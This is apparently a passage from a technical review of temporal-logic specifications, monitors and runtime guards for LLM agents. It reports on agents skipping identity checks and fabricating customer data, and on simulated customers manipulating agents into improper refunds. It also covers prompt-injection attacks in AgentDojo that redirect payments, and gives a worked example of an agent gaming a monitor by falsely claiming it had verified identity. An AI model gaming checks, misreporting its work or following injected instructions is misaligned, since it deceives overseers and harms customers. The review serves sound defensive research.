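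The bound can still be useful if the shop knows how much its real customers differ from those in the test. If no kind of conversation is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test. With c = 10, 300 runs without a violation give a bound of about 10%. If a kind of conversation occurs in use but never in the test, no such c exists and the test gives no bound.

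Some tests deliberately use an unusual distribution of conditions. Chang and colleagues had a search program choose the conditions of each simulated drive, using earlier results to look for more violations. The rule-based agent broke a rule in 76.6% of runs. Such a search is a good way to find failures, but this figure is not an estimate of how often the agent would break a rule in everyday traffic. The 3/N bound would also not apply if such a search found no violations, because the runs depend on each other and do not come from the distribution of ordinary drives.

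## Specification results as feedback for development

The shop's tests show that its refund agent sometimes pays before checking the customer's identity. A developer can use this result to find the cause and repair it by hand, to rank several outputs and train the model to prefer the better ones, to set the model's reward for each run in reinforcement learning, or to stop the agent from producing outputs that break the rule.

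### Locating a fault

The violated formula shows which requirement failed, and the step at which the violation became permanent shows roughly where in the run. For a premature refund, that step is the refund itself. A missed logging deadline is harder to trace, because the violation appears only when the time runs out, and the cause may be a prompt that never mentions logging.

A model checker gives more detail because it returns a complete sequence of states that breaks the rule. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, asked the language model Llama 2 for instructions on turning right at a traffic light. The instructions were to look for cars from the left, then for pedestrians on the right, and then to turn. The model checker found a sequence in which the light turns red and a car arrives from the left just after the pedestrian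 check. The car following the instructions turns anyway, because they don't include a second look to the left. A developer can see from this sequence that the instructions need one.

Sorting violations by type also helps developers choose a fix. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models as customer-service agents. In airline tasks, GLM-4-9B acted without the required identity check in 42% of runs. In retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B never did this, but it made up data such as customer details in 94% of runs. A clearer prompt might fix the skipped check. For the invented data, Sah and colleagues propose a conventional program that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call.

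### Ranking outputs to make training data

Yang and colleagues also used the model checker to produce training data, in five steps:

1. Llama 2 writes several sets of instructions for the same driving task.
2. It rewrites each set in a fixed vocabulary of propositions and actions, such as "green traffic light" and "turn right".
3. A parser turns each set into a finite-state controller.
4. The model checker combines the controller with a model of the traffic and checks 15 temporal-logic rules.
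5. For every two sets of instructions, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred answer.

With m answers for each of N tasks, this gives up to N × m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the experiment used about 3,000. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on the pairs. If x is the task, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, training increases

[log P(y⁺|x) − log P₀(y⁺|x)] − [log P(y⁻|x) − log P₀(y⁻|x)],

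where P is the model in training and P₀ the original model. The value starts at zero and grows as the model shifts probability from rejected answers to preferred ones. Usually people choose the preferred answers, which is slow and expensive.

The share of satisfied rules rose from 60% to 90%, and it also rose on driving tasks outside the training data. In a driving simulator, the controllers satisfied each of five rules more often than before.

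However, the ranking and the evaluation used the same 15 rules, so the result depends on how good those rules are. A car that never moves would satisfy all five rules the paper gives as examples. One of them requires the car to stop eventually if there is a pedestrian, so a car that stopped only after hitting the pedestrian would satisfy it. The improved instructions for the right turn say to observe the traffic light but not what to do if it is red, yet they satisfy all 15 rules. Counting satisfied rules also ignores which rules matter most.

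Part of the gain may come from wording. Llama 2 changed "start moving forward" to "go straight" when it translated the original answer for the right turn into the fixed vocabulary. Yang and colleagues also wanted the training to reduce such translation mistakes, but a model that makes fewer of them does not necessarily know more about driving.

Later work keeps the automatic checks but uses them differently. *LAD-VF* (2025) uses verification results to improve the prompt, so the model needs no training. *LogicGuard* (2025) presents a critic for agents in simulated or physical environments, and its temporal-logic formulas describe efficient rather than safe behaviour. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) is closest to the original method. It builds DPO pairs by running a planning program on the model's outputs, but those outputs are planning problems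 and the checks do not use temporal logic.

### Temporal-logic rewards

A ranking shows which of two runs is better but not by how much. A numerical score, such as Elkoussy and Perez's compliance score, also shows the size of the difference, and it gives partial credit to a run that satisfies only some of the rules. Elkoussy and Perez used their score to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 300 short tasks. The tasks came from 15 patterns and needed three to seven tool calls, with up to two more added to some tasks to keep the model from memorising sequences.

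The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the model 16 times on each task and makes the actions from the better runs more likely. If all 16 runs get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task, which is a common problem when only perfect runs earn a reward. The reward here was

R = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × e^(−d).

The answer term is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance d measures how far the agent's tool calls are from a correct sequence. A missing, extra or wrong call adds 1, and a call to the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. For example, a run with one wrong argument and one extra call has d = 1.5, which makes the last factor 0.22. If its compliance is 0.7 and its answer is wrong but in the right format, the reward is 0.35 + 0.025 + 0.056, or about 0.43.

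| Test tasks | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new values (83) | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Unseen patterns (39) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Unseen tool names (39) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark (360) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

On the full benchmark, the small trained model gave about as many correct answers as the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash does without such training (55.6%). Its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Before training, it often cycled through the same tools without making progress, which also broke the rules on order. On the shorter tasks in the first three rows, the number of calls hardly changed, so the gains there must have another cause.

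Elkoussy and Perez see the strongest evidence of a transferable skill in the benchmark tasks that have no counterpart in training. Correct answers on these rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. That is a large improvement, but it amounts to about 14 correct answers out of 30 instead of 4, on tasks that all follow one pattern.

One pattern, nested loops with branching, stayed at 0% correct after training. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the reward gives the model nothing to learn from if it cannot produce even part of a correct run. Correct answers also fell on the simple two-by-two nested loop from the training set, from six out of seven (85.7%) to one (14.3%).

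The paper plays down this second failure by describing the original successes as nearly vacuous, on the grounds that the untrained model made very few calls and did not really execute the loop. This is hard to believe, since the model had given the exact number in six of seven cases and scored 0.956 for compliance. The rules for each task come from a complete correct run and include the number of calls, so a run that skipped the loop should have failed many of them. With only seven tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain, but it looks like a real loss of ability.

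The experiment also does not show how much the formulas contributed. Elkoussy and Perez report results for only one set of weights, and a reward for correct answers alone might have worked as well.

### Blocking calls during a run

The same formulas can check each tool call before it takes effect. Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of responding to a violation. "Block-and-warn" rejects the call and sends the agent a warning, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" also rejects the call and lets the agent try again, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Each model had 360 runs per setting:

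| Model | Compliance, no blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct, no blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
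| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |

Soft-block lowered compliance for three models (the paper's text says it was the worst setting for four). Enforcing rules can lead to more violations because many rules require the agent to do something. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay three times without an identity check, and the program ends the run. The agent has made no premature refund, but it has never checked identity or answered the customer, so it fails every rule that requires those steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate on checks for taking the right branch fell from 65% without blocking to 21% with soft-block.

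Stopping can also do direct harm. If the run ends between the refund and the log entry, the shop's records are wrong.

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered the share of correct answers for five. The average share rose by about 2 percentage points, entirely because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23 points. Without blocking, it had solved nearly all the tasks while rarely following the required order, so the blocks probably interrupted calculations that would have succeeded.

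After a warning, the models seldom repeated the blocked call unchanged (at most about 4% of the time for any type of rule), but they had difficulty finding a better way to continue.

### Automata-guided beam search

Blocking happens only after the model has written a complete tool call, while constrained generation intervenes as the model selects each token (a word or part of a word). *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of constrained generation that works for any LTL formula on finite traces.

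The method first converts the formula into a finite-state machine and calculates the distance in tokens from each state to the nearest accepting state. Suppose a text must contain the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. If "cat" takes one token, "politician" three and the end marker one, the starting distance is 5. A state from which the text can never satisfy the formula, such as one where it has ended without "cat", has infinite distance.

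The model then writes the text by beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most promising. At each step, the method excludes every token that would leave more distance to cover than there are tokens left. It also raises the scores of tokens that lead towards an accepting state. The strength of this push is

α = α₀ + (1 − α₀) × min(1, (d/r)^γ),

where d is the distance, r the number of tokens left, α₀ the minimum push and γ a setting for how sharply it increases. With α₀ = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 5, the push is 0.55 when 50 tokens are left, 0.75 when 10 are left and 1 when only 5 are left. A push of 1 makes a helpful token about as likely as the model's favourite.

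Collura and colleagues prove that the result satisfies the formula if the starting distance doesn't exceed the maximum length. In their experiments on text generation and on classifying sequences of images, every output satisfied its formula. Text quality matched or nearly matched that of the best existing methods. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the method finds the most probable text that satisfies the formula.

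The method also needs propositions that depend only on the model's own output, such as whether a text contains "cat", which a program can easily check. The method could force the refund agent to write a call to the identity tool before a call to the refund tool, but no choice of tokens can ensure that the identity check succeeds, because that depends on whether the customer's details match the database.

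### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose trace contains the arguments and result of every tool call, along with relevant facts from the shop's database. A typical rule is that the agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. A solver then checks whether any continuation can satisfy the rules. If none can, Agent-C rejects the call. This happens, for example, when the agent tries to open an order without having looked up the customer.

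After a rejection, the model tries again. With open models, Agent-C can return to the point where the model chose the tool and have the model generate a new call from there. Providers of closed models don't give access to all token probabilities, so Agent-C must resend the whole prompt. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records an error message for the next step.

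Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The table gives the share of runs that followed all the rules and the share that also completed the task:

| Tasks and model | Followed rules, no guard | With Agent-C | Also completed task, no guard | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
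| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated customer tried to make the agent break the rules, for example by demanding a refund to an account other than the one used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action in 29% of runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C. For Qwen3-32B, the checks lengthened the average run by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

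The completion figures exclude runs that finished the task but broke a rule, so Agent-C may have reduced the total number of completed tasks while increasing the number completed properly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks, any such loss was at most 3 percentage points. Without a guard, 76.5% of runs completed the task properly and 7% broke a rule, so at most 83.5% completed it at all. For a shop, the number completed properly is usually what matters. AgentSpec, an older rule-based guard, did slightly better than Agent-C on this measure in one case, reaching 38.7% for Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, but about a fifth of its runs broke a rule.

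The paper's theorems predict the 100% figure. They guarantee that every call Agent-C accepts leaves the rules satisfiable, and that every run that ends normally satisfies them. The second guarantee does not cover runs that end with an error, for example because the agent stops before a required log entry. The theorems also assume that no other program changes the database between the check and the call.

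Agent-C's guarantee covers only the rules as written and the facts as recorded. Some rules require the customer's confirmation, which the agent records by calling a tool named "action_confirmed". Agent-C can ensure that the agent calls this tool before the purchase or cancellation, but not that the customer actually said yes.

### The cost of enforcement

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a checker is perfectly safe but useless if it refuses every action. The paper therefore sets a minimum level of safety and, among the thresholds that meet it, chooses the one that lets through the most correct actions.

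The best-known evidence for a high cost comes from Sah and colleagues, who also used τ-bench. Dantas and colleagues summarise the result in their review: blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. This sounds as if blocking had ruined the agents. The detailed results, here for a verifier that knew the domain's rules, do not support that reading:

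| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | With verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely even without a verifier, and adding one hardly changed the number of completed tasks. The verifier's clearest drawback was the extra computation, as agents with a verifier and a planning step used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

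The 94% figure applies to one model on retail tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. In the same model's retail runs with the verifier, nearly all the completed tasks still contained a violation. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, and it probably missed most of the invented customer details, which a separate program found afterwards. In one run without a verifier, a customer did not want to give any personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system returned an account, and the agent completed the task.

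Agent-C had much better results on the same benchmark, even with a small model, Qwen3-8B, which completed 42% of retail tasks within the rules. Part of the difference may come from what each study counts as a violation. The example rule from Kamath and colleagues requires that a customer lookup succeed and that the order belong to the customer it found. An agent could satisfy this rule with invented details that happened to match an account, but Sah and colleagues would count that as unsafe.

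Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single, unreplicated study. They also call for methods that help an agent find a safe new plan after a block. Elkoussy and Perez's results support the need for such methods, since their models accepted most blocks but often failed to finish the task correctly. TRAC's success with replacing risky actions also supports it.

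### Optimising against a specification

If developers train a system to satisfy a specification, the specification may stop being a good measure of the system's behaviour. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target.

In 100 conversations where the refund agent should check identity, it might do so in 60, only write "I have verified your identity" in 2, and do neither in 38. If the labelling function accepts the sentence as a check, the monitor passes 62 conversations, 97% of them correctly. A reward based on the monitor is the same for a real check and for the sentence, but the sentence is easier to produce. If training makes the agent write it in the other 38 conversations, the pass rate rises from 62% to 100%, while the number of real checks stays at 60.

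The same can happen when a rule is missing, or when the agent satisfies a rule vacuously, for example by learning to avoid refunds altogether. In a real case, the reinforcement-learning agents that reversed through red lights had learned to exploit a situation where the labels were unreliable.

The problem is more serious when the formulas leave more freedom. The compliance rules of Elkoussy and Perez fix the tools, their order, their arguments and the number of calls, so an agent can hardly satisfy them all without doing the task. A single rule such as "never reveal a card number" is much easier to satisfy that way. The satisfaction rate is least useful as a measurement when constrained generation guarantees that every output satisfies the formula, because the rate is then always 100% and contains no information about the model.

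The most direct test would be to train on some formulas and measure others. For example, the shop could train its agent on the identity rule and the log rule, then check whether the agent also became better or worse at protecting card numbers. None of the training experiments described here did quite this. Yang and colleagues held out driving tasks but not rules, and they expected some overfitting to the domain. Elkoussy and Perez tested unseen patterns with new formulas, but these formulas were of the same six types as in training. The rise in compliance from 0.628 to 0.803 shows that the model learned more than the individual formulas. It is unknown whether the model would also follow rules about privacy or timing, which the six types do not cover.

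Another way to check for reward gaming is to use a measure of success that is independent of the reward. Elkoussy and Perez argue that their model did not game the reward, because compliance, correct answers and closeness to the correct sequence all improved together. But all three were part of the reward, so this would be expected. The exact answers on unseen patterns are better evidence, because a model can hardly get those right by exploiting a gap in the formulas.

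The blocking experiments give mixed evidence on whether enforcement makes compliance a worse measure of correctness. With block-and-warn, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-26B all had higher compliance scores but fewer correct answers, so anyone who looked only at compliance would have thought these agents had improved. Yet across 84 combinations of model and task pattern, the correlation between compliance and correct answers rose from 0.60 without blocking to 0.73 with it. The correlation should have fallen if enforcement had made compliance a worse measure, although a difference this size could be due to chance.

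The evidence so far does not show that training on temporal-logic formulas generally makes them useless as measures, but the experiments were not designed to detect this effect. A shop that trains its agent on some of its rules should keep others out of training, count how many justified refunds the agent pays, and have people read a sample of the conversations that passed. The withheld rules also become less useful as measures if the shop keeps choosing the version of the agent that does best on them.

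## The case against a universal specification

The shop's requirements reflect how one shop works. Another shop might want approval for refunds above $200 instead of $500, and a bank or a self-driving car needs mostly different rules. A universal specification would correctly judge every system of a kind in every setting. People who doubt that one can exist may be making any of three claims:

- No single specification suits every deployment.
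- Some tasks have no complete specification, meaning one that accepts exactly the acceptable traces.
- No general specification is useful.

Two shops with different approval rules for refunds are enough to support the claim that no single specification suits every deployment. If an agent pays a $300 refund without approval, one shop's rules allow this and the other's forbid it. A specification that ignores this difference must give one of the shops the wrong verdict.

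General specifications can still be useful. Both shops object to a refund without an identity check, so G(refund → O verified) is useful in both, although it is far from a complete specification of either agent's job. More generally, if some traces are unacceptable everywhere, a specification that rejects only those traces produces no false alarms, and each shop can add its own rules for the rest.

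*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) comes closer to the claim that no general specification is useful. It argues that the behaviour of most AI systems "does not lend itself to formalization", because the relation between inputs and outputs is open to interpretation. It makes an exception for systems with numerical inputs and outputs, such as chess programs and autopilots. The argument is persuasive for the refund agent's tone. But the agent also calls a refund tool with an order number and an amount, which need no interpretation. For agents like this, the argument limits how much behaviour a specification can cover, but a monitor can still check the tool calls.

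More specific arguments against a universal specification rest on four difficulties: some concepts are undefined, some rules vary between settings, some rules conflict, and some requirements cannot be checked from a single trace.

### Concepts without a formal definition

ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, assumes that engineers can completely specify the safety requirements of each piece of software. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) doubt that engineers can do this for pedestrian recognition, because rules seem to capture such categories only partly and people also need examples. They estimate that without a specification, only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods still apply, even if engineers understand the software's inner workings.

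Salay and Czarnecki propose a partial specification. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is very probably a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a person in a wheelchair does not meet it. A necessary condition is being less than 8 feet tall, which most bins also meet. A monitor could use both conditions to check a detector's answers and return no verdict on objects that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. The conditions have exceptions, such as mannequins and people on stilts, and Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the conditions hold with high likelihood.

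The conditions also rely on concepts such as "leg" and "head", which are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Some requirements avoid this problem. For example, shifting an image one pixel to the right should not change whether the detector reports a pedestrian. Engineers can test this without defining a pedestrian, although a detector that never reports one would also pass.

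Another reply is to let a trained network serve as the definition. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network f that drives a car and must slow down at stop signs. Instead of describing stop signs in logic, they train a second network g to recognise them. For every camera image x, the requirement is then

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

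They call g a specification network and suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks. A verifier can try to prove that the requirement holds for all images, and a monitor can check it frame by frame.

This makes the requirement precise, but it replaces "stop sign" with "whatever g recognises as a stop sign". Suppose f ignores 2% of stop signs and g misses 2%. The check catches 98% of f's failures if the two networks' errors are independent, but none if g misses the same signs that f ignores. Xie and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to train g on different data from f, and preferably to give it a different architecture.

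A definition learned from data can also become outdated. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many of the datasets were made. A detector trained on such data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, although scooters move much faster. If f and g both learned from older data, they would make the same mistake.

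Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult concept. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) think that specifying a learned component may be impossible if its task resembles a Turing test, and they recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, a car could be required to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving, with no mention of pedestrians. This is probably the best reply for safety requirements, because "object" is easier to define than "pedestrian". However, a car that treats a drifting plastic bag like a child will brake too often, and relaxing the rule for bags would require the car to tell the two apart.

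The difficulty with "pedestrian" therefore supports the claim that some tasks have no complete specification. Partial specifications may still be useful, and Salay and Czarnecki recommend using them to check training data, guide training and monitor the finished system.

### Rules that vary and rules that conflict

Alamdari and colleagues point out that acceptable behaviour depends on the product, the sector and the jurisdiction. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) doubt that a formula could in general forbid "graphic images", because what counts as graphic depends on the cultural context.

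The natural reply is to make the setting part of the formula:

(shop₁ → φ₁) ∧ (shop₂ → φ₂) ∧ …

Here shop₁ is true throughout every trace from the first shop, and φ₁ contains that shop's rules. For a fixed list of shops, this single specification is correct for all of them. But it is really a collection of local specifications, and someone has to write and update each one.

The collection also fails silently in an unlisted setting. If a third shop uses the specification, the left-hand condition of every implication is false, so every implication is true and the agent gets a perfect result whatever it does. The fix is to add a rule that at least one listed setting must apply.

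Unlisted actions cause a similar problem. Barke and Murali describe an agent that must answer emails from a certain sender. It reads an email, leaks a password and then replies. The agent satisfies the rule about replying, and no proposition describes the leak. They suggest listing the permitted actions and treating everything else as a violation. That would catch the leak, but it would also flag harmless actions that nobody had listed.

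Adding the setting to a specification does not resolve disagreements between people in the same setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people often disagree about how AI systems should behave, and that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is hard to define precisely. A temporal-logic formula can state one view exactly, but someone still has to choose which view to formalise.

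Even a rule that everyone accepts can fail to serve its purpose once someone formalises it. Alamdari and colleagues warn of the "Formalism Trap", in which a formal representation fails to capture the full complexity of a social concept. Suppose the shop wants its agent to treat customers with respect, and writes this as "greet the customer and never use an insult". An agent could follow both rules while repeatedly asking customers with foreign names to prove who they are. Most people would call this disrespectful, but the monitor would report no violation.

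The choice of rules also reflects someone's interests. Identity checks and approvals mainly protect the shop from fraud, while the reply deadline and the correct refund amount protect the customer. None of the shop's four requirements obliges the agent to pay a justified refund, so the records may show no violations when the agent wrongly refuses one. This is a good reason to involve customers in writing the specification, but a weaker reason to avoid formulas, because a policy in plain English can leave out the same duty, and the omission is at least easier to find in a list of formulas.

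Requirements can also conflict. Suppose a customer asks the shop to delete all personal data, but the log rule requires a record of the refund. The usual solution is to rank the rules, for instance with a rulebook. This works within one shop, but one country may prioritize keeping the record while another prioritizes deleting it. The ranking then has to depend on the setting, just as the rules do.

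### Requirements beyond a single trace

Suppose an agent pays refunds to customers called Anna and refuses the same refunds to customers called Ahmed. No LTL formula can detect this by checking one conversation at a time. A fair agent that pays both customers could have produced the conversation with Anna, and a fair agent that refuses both could have produced the one with Ahmed. Any formula that accepts all conversations of both fair agents therefore also accepts all conversations of the unfair one.

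The requirement compares two runs, so it needs a logic with quantifiers over traces. HyperLTL is such a logic. In simplified notation, the rule is

∀π ∀π′ (π and π′ differ only in the customer's name → (F refund in π ↔ F refund in π′)).

Testers can check whether a user's name affects the system's response by sending the same request under two names. Recorded conversations are less useful because, although ten thousand of them form about 50 million pairs, hardly any pair will differ only in the name.

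Barke and Murali match other requirements to other logics. Checking that an output does not depend on material from an untrusted source also requires comparing runs. Their list also includes arithmetic and probability, which some of the earlier tolerances already needed. A rule against acting on beliefs that later evidence has contradicted needs a logic of knowledge and belief. Some of their examples are already common in research on agents, while others are proposals.

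Specifications over tool calls can also miss harm that depends on the meaning of free text. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules about tool calls to R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice, which leave no sign in the order of tool calls.

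One alternative to a universal specification is to use several formalisms together. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system that sends the same events to different kinds of monitor. In one example, an agent repairs computer systems after an incident. A temporal monitor checks that the agent has approval and a recent backup point before it changes anything, while an ordinary program checks where the agent sends its report and what the report contains. AgenticRV translates the monitors' verdicts into a common set (permit, reject, inconclusive and error) so that it can decide whether to block an action.

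Each monitor receives only some of the recorded information. Ferrando proves that exact verdicts are possible if and only if any two traces that look the same to the monitor have the same correct verdict. For example, if a monitor receives no information about a report's recipient, a report to the company's auditor may look the same as one to a competitor, in which case no method of evaluation can tell them apart.

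Leaving out events that seem irrelevant can also change a verdict. Suppose the approval must be among the last six events before the repair, and the agent runs ten diagnostic tests between the two. The approval is too old in the full trace, but it appears recent if the monitor doesn't receive the diagnostic events.

A team that uses several formalisms can check a wider range of requirements. However, a logical test for conflicts cannot detect a contradiction between an LTL rule and an instruction to an LLM judge. Using language models to judge free text also reintroduces their labelling errors.

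### A test of five generic rules

Kekatos and colleagues provide the most direct test of general rules for agents. Their five approval rules, which they did not tailor to any application, cover deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings.

Results on AgentDojo's recorded runs varied widely between the four task groups. The last column gives the share of attacks flagged divided by the share of ordinary runs flagged.

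| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% | 4.1 |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 1.5 |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 62.9% | 21.7% | 2.9 |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% | 2.4 |

The rules caught the most attacks in banking, but they flagged almost every run there, so an alarm was weaker evidence of an attack than in any other domain. In travel they flagged few runs, with or without attacks. Even the overall result would be of limited use in practice, because if one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

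This evidence against general rules is weaker than it looks, because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals and so could not test the rules properly. Each agent receives a single message and then works alone, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In STAC, the other collection of attacks, users send 2.6 messages on average, but only 3 of 483 runs contain an approval before the harmful step.

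Missing timestamps did not affect these figures, because the five rules set no time limits. But without timestamps, stricter rules could not be tested, such as one under which a customer's consent expires after 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues tried such rules on logs they had written themselves. The monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. This shows that the logic can express the rule, but not how well the rule would work in practice.

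Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where simulated customers talk with the agent, to find out whether approvals are generally rare. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer clearly gave permission before the agent changed anything. They conclude that the shortage of approvals is specific to the attack collections, and that the general rules would have approvals to check in data like this.

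Going by Kekatos and colleagues' own figures, approvals would probably solve only part of the problem. The agent made a change in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, so about 36% of all runs contained a change without a recognised approval. If these changes all counted as risky, the rules would flag a larger share of runs than the 29.3% in AgentDojo. Some of the alarms would be correct, because τ-bench requires confirmation and agents sometimes skip it. Others would be false, because the customer had agreed in words the search did not recognise. Kekatos and colleagues could not measure how well the rules separate attacks from ordinary runs in τ-bench, because it contains no labelled attacks.

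The labelling function, which sorted tools by keywords in their names, also caused errors. At first, it counted any tool whose name contained "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. That included "invite_user_to_slack", so inviting someone to a chat counted as approving all later actions. Correcting this and a related mistake raised the overall detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%. Even with a general formula, therefore, someone has to determine what each tool in a deployment does.

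More specific rules did better even without approvals. In an ordinary banking run, the agent reads an email with an invoice, looks up past transactions and pays a supplier whose account number appears in them. In an attack, the agent makes the same three calls, but the account number comes only from the text of a malicious email. The general payment rule flags both runs, while a rule that flags only payments to accounts missing from the earlier records flags just the attack. A similar rule for email flags messages to addresses not in the user's contacts or calendar.

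| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace: any sending or sharing of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace: email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

These percentages are for single rules, so they are not comparable with those for all five together. The more specific payment rule removed 45% of the false alarms and 12% of the detections. The email rule removed 28% of the false alarms and 8% of the detections. There were only 25 ordinary banking runs and 46 ordinary workspace runs, but the payment rule also reduced false alarms for 20 of the 22 models in AgentDojo and left them unchanged for the other two. Kekatos and colleagues stress that no ordinary run gained an alarm, but none could have, because the specific rules flag a subset of what the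 general ones flag.

Kekatos and colleagues also found that attackers can tamper with the trace, so a verdict is only as trustworthy as the record behind it.

The payment rule is specific to banking, but more than one bank could use it. This suggests that many organisations can share a specification that is still specific enough to be useful. A shop could use a version that flags refunds to any account other than the one that paid for the order.

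### Learning a specification from examples

If every deployment needs its own specification, it would help to generate specifications automatically. A language model could translate the rules from English, or a program could learn a formula from examples of behaviour.

In the standard version of this problem, described in Neider and Roy's (2025) survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, the program receives a set of acceptable traces and a set of unacceptable ones. It looks for the smallest formula that every acceptable trace satisfies and every unacceptable trace violates. Without the preference for small formulas, it could list the differences between the traces, which would fit the examples but would not help classify new traces.

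A small example shows how much choice remains. The shop labels two traces. "Identity check, refund, log entry" is acceptable, and "refund, log entry" is not. At least four formulas fit both labels, but they disagree about other traces:

| Formula | Refund, check | Message only | Check, message, refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| verified | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| F verified | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
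| G(refund → Y verified) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| G(refund → O verified) | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

The smallest formula is *verified*, which requires the conversation to begin with an identity check. A program that favours small formulas would choose it, but the shop would not want to reject everyone who only asks about opening hours. The formula G(refund → Y verified) requires the check in the step just before every refund, so it forbids even a short message in between. Only the last formula matches what the shop wants.

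More examples narrow the set of specifications that fit, but rarely to just one. If a shop accepts a $450 refund without approval and rejects a $620 one, the limit for refunds without approval could be any amount between them.

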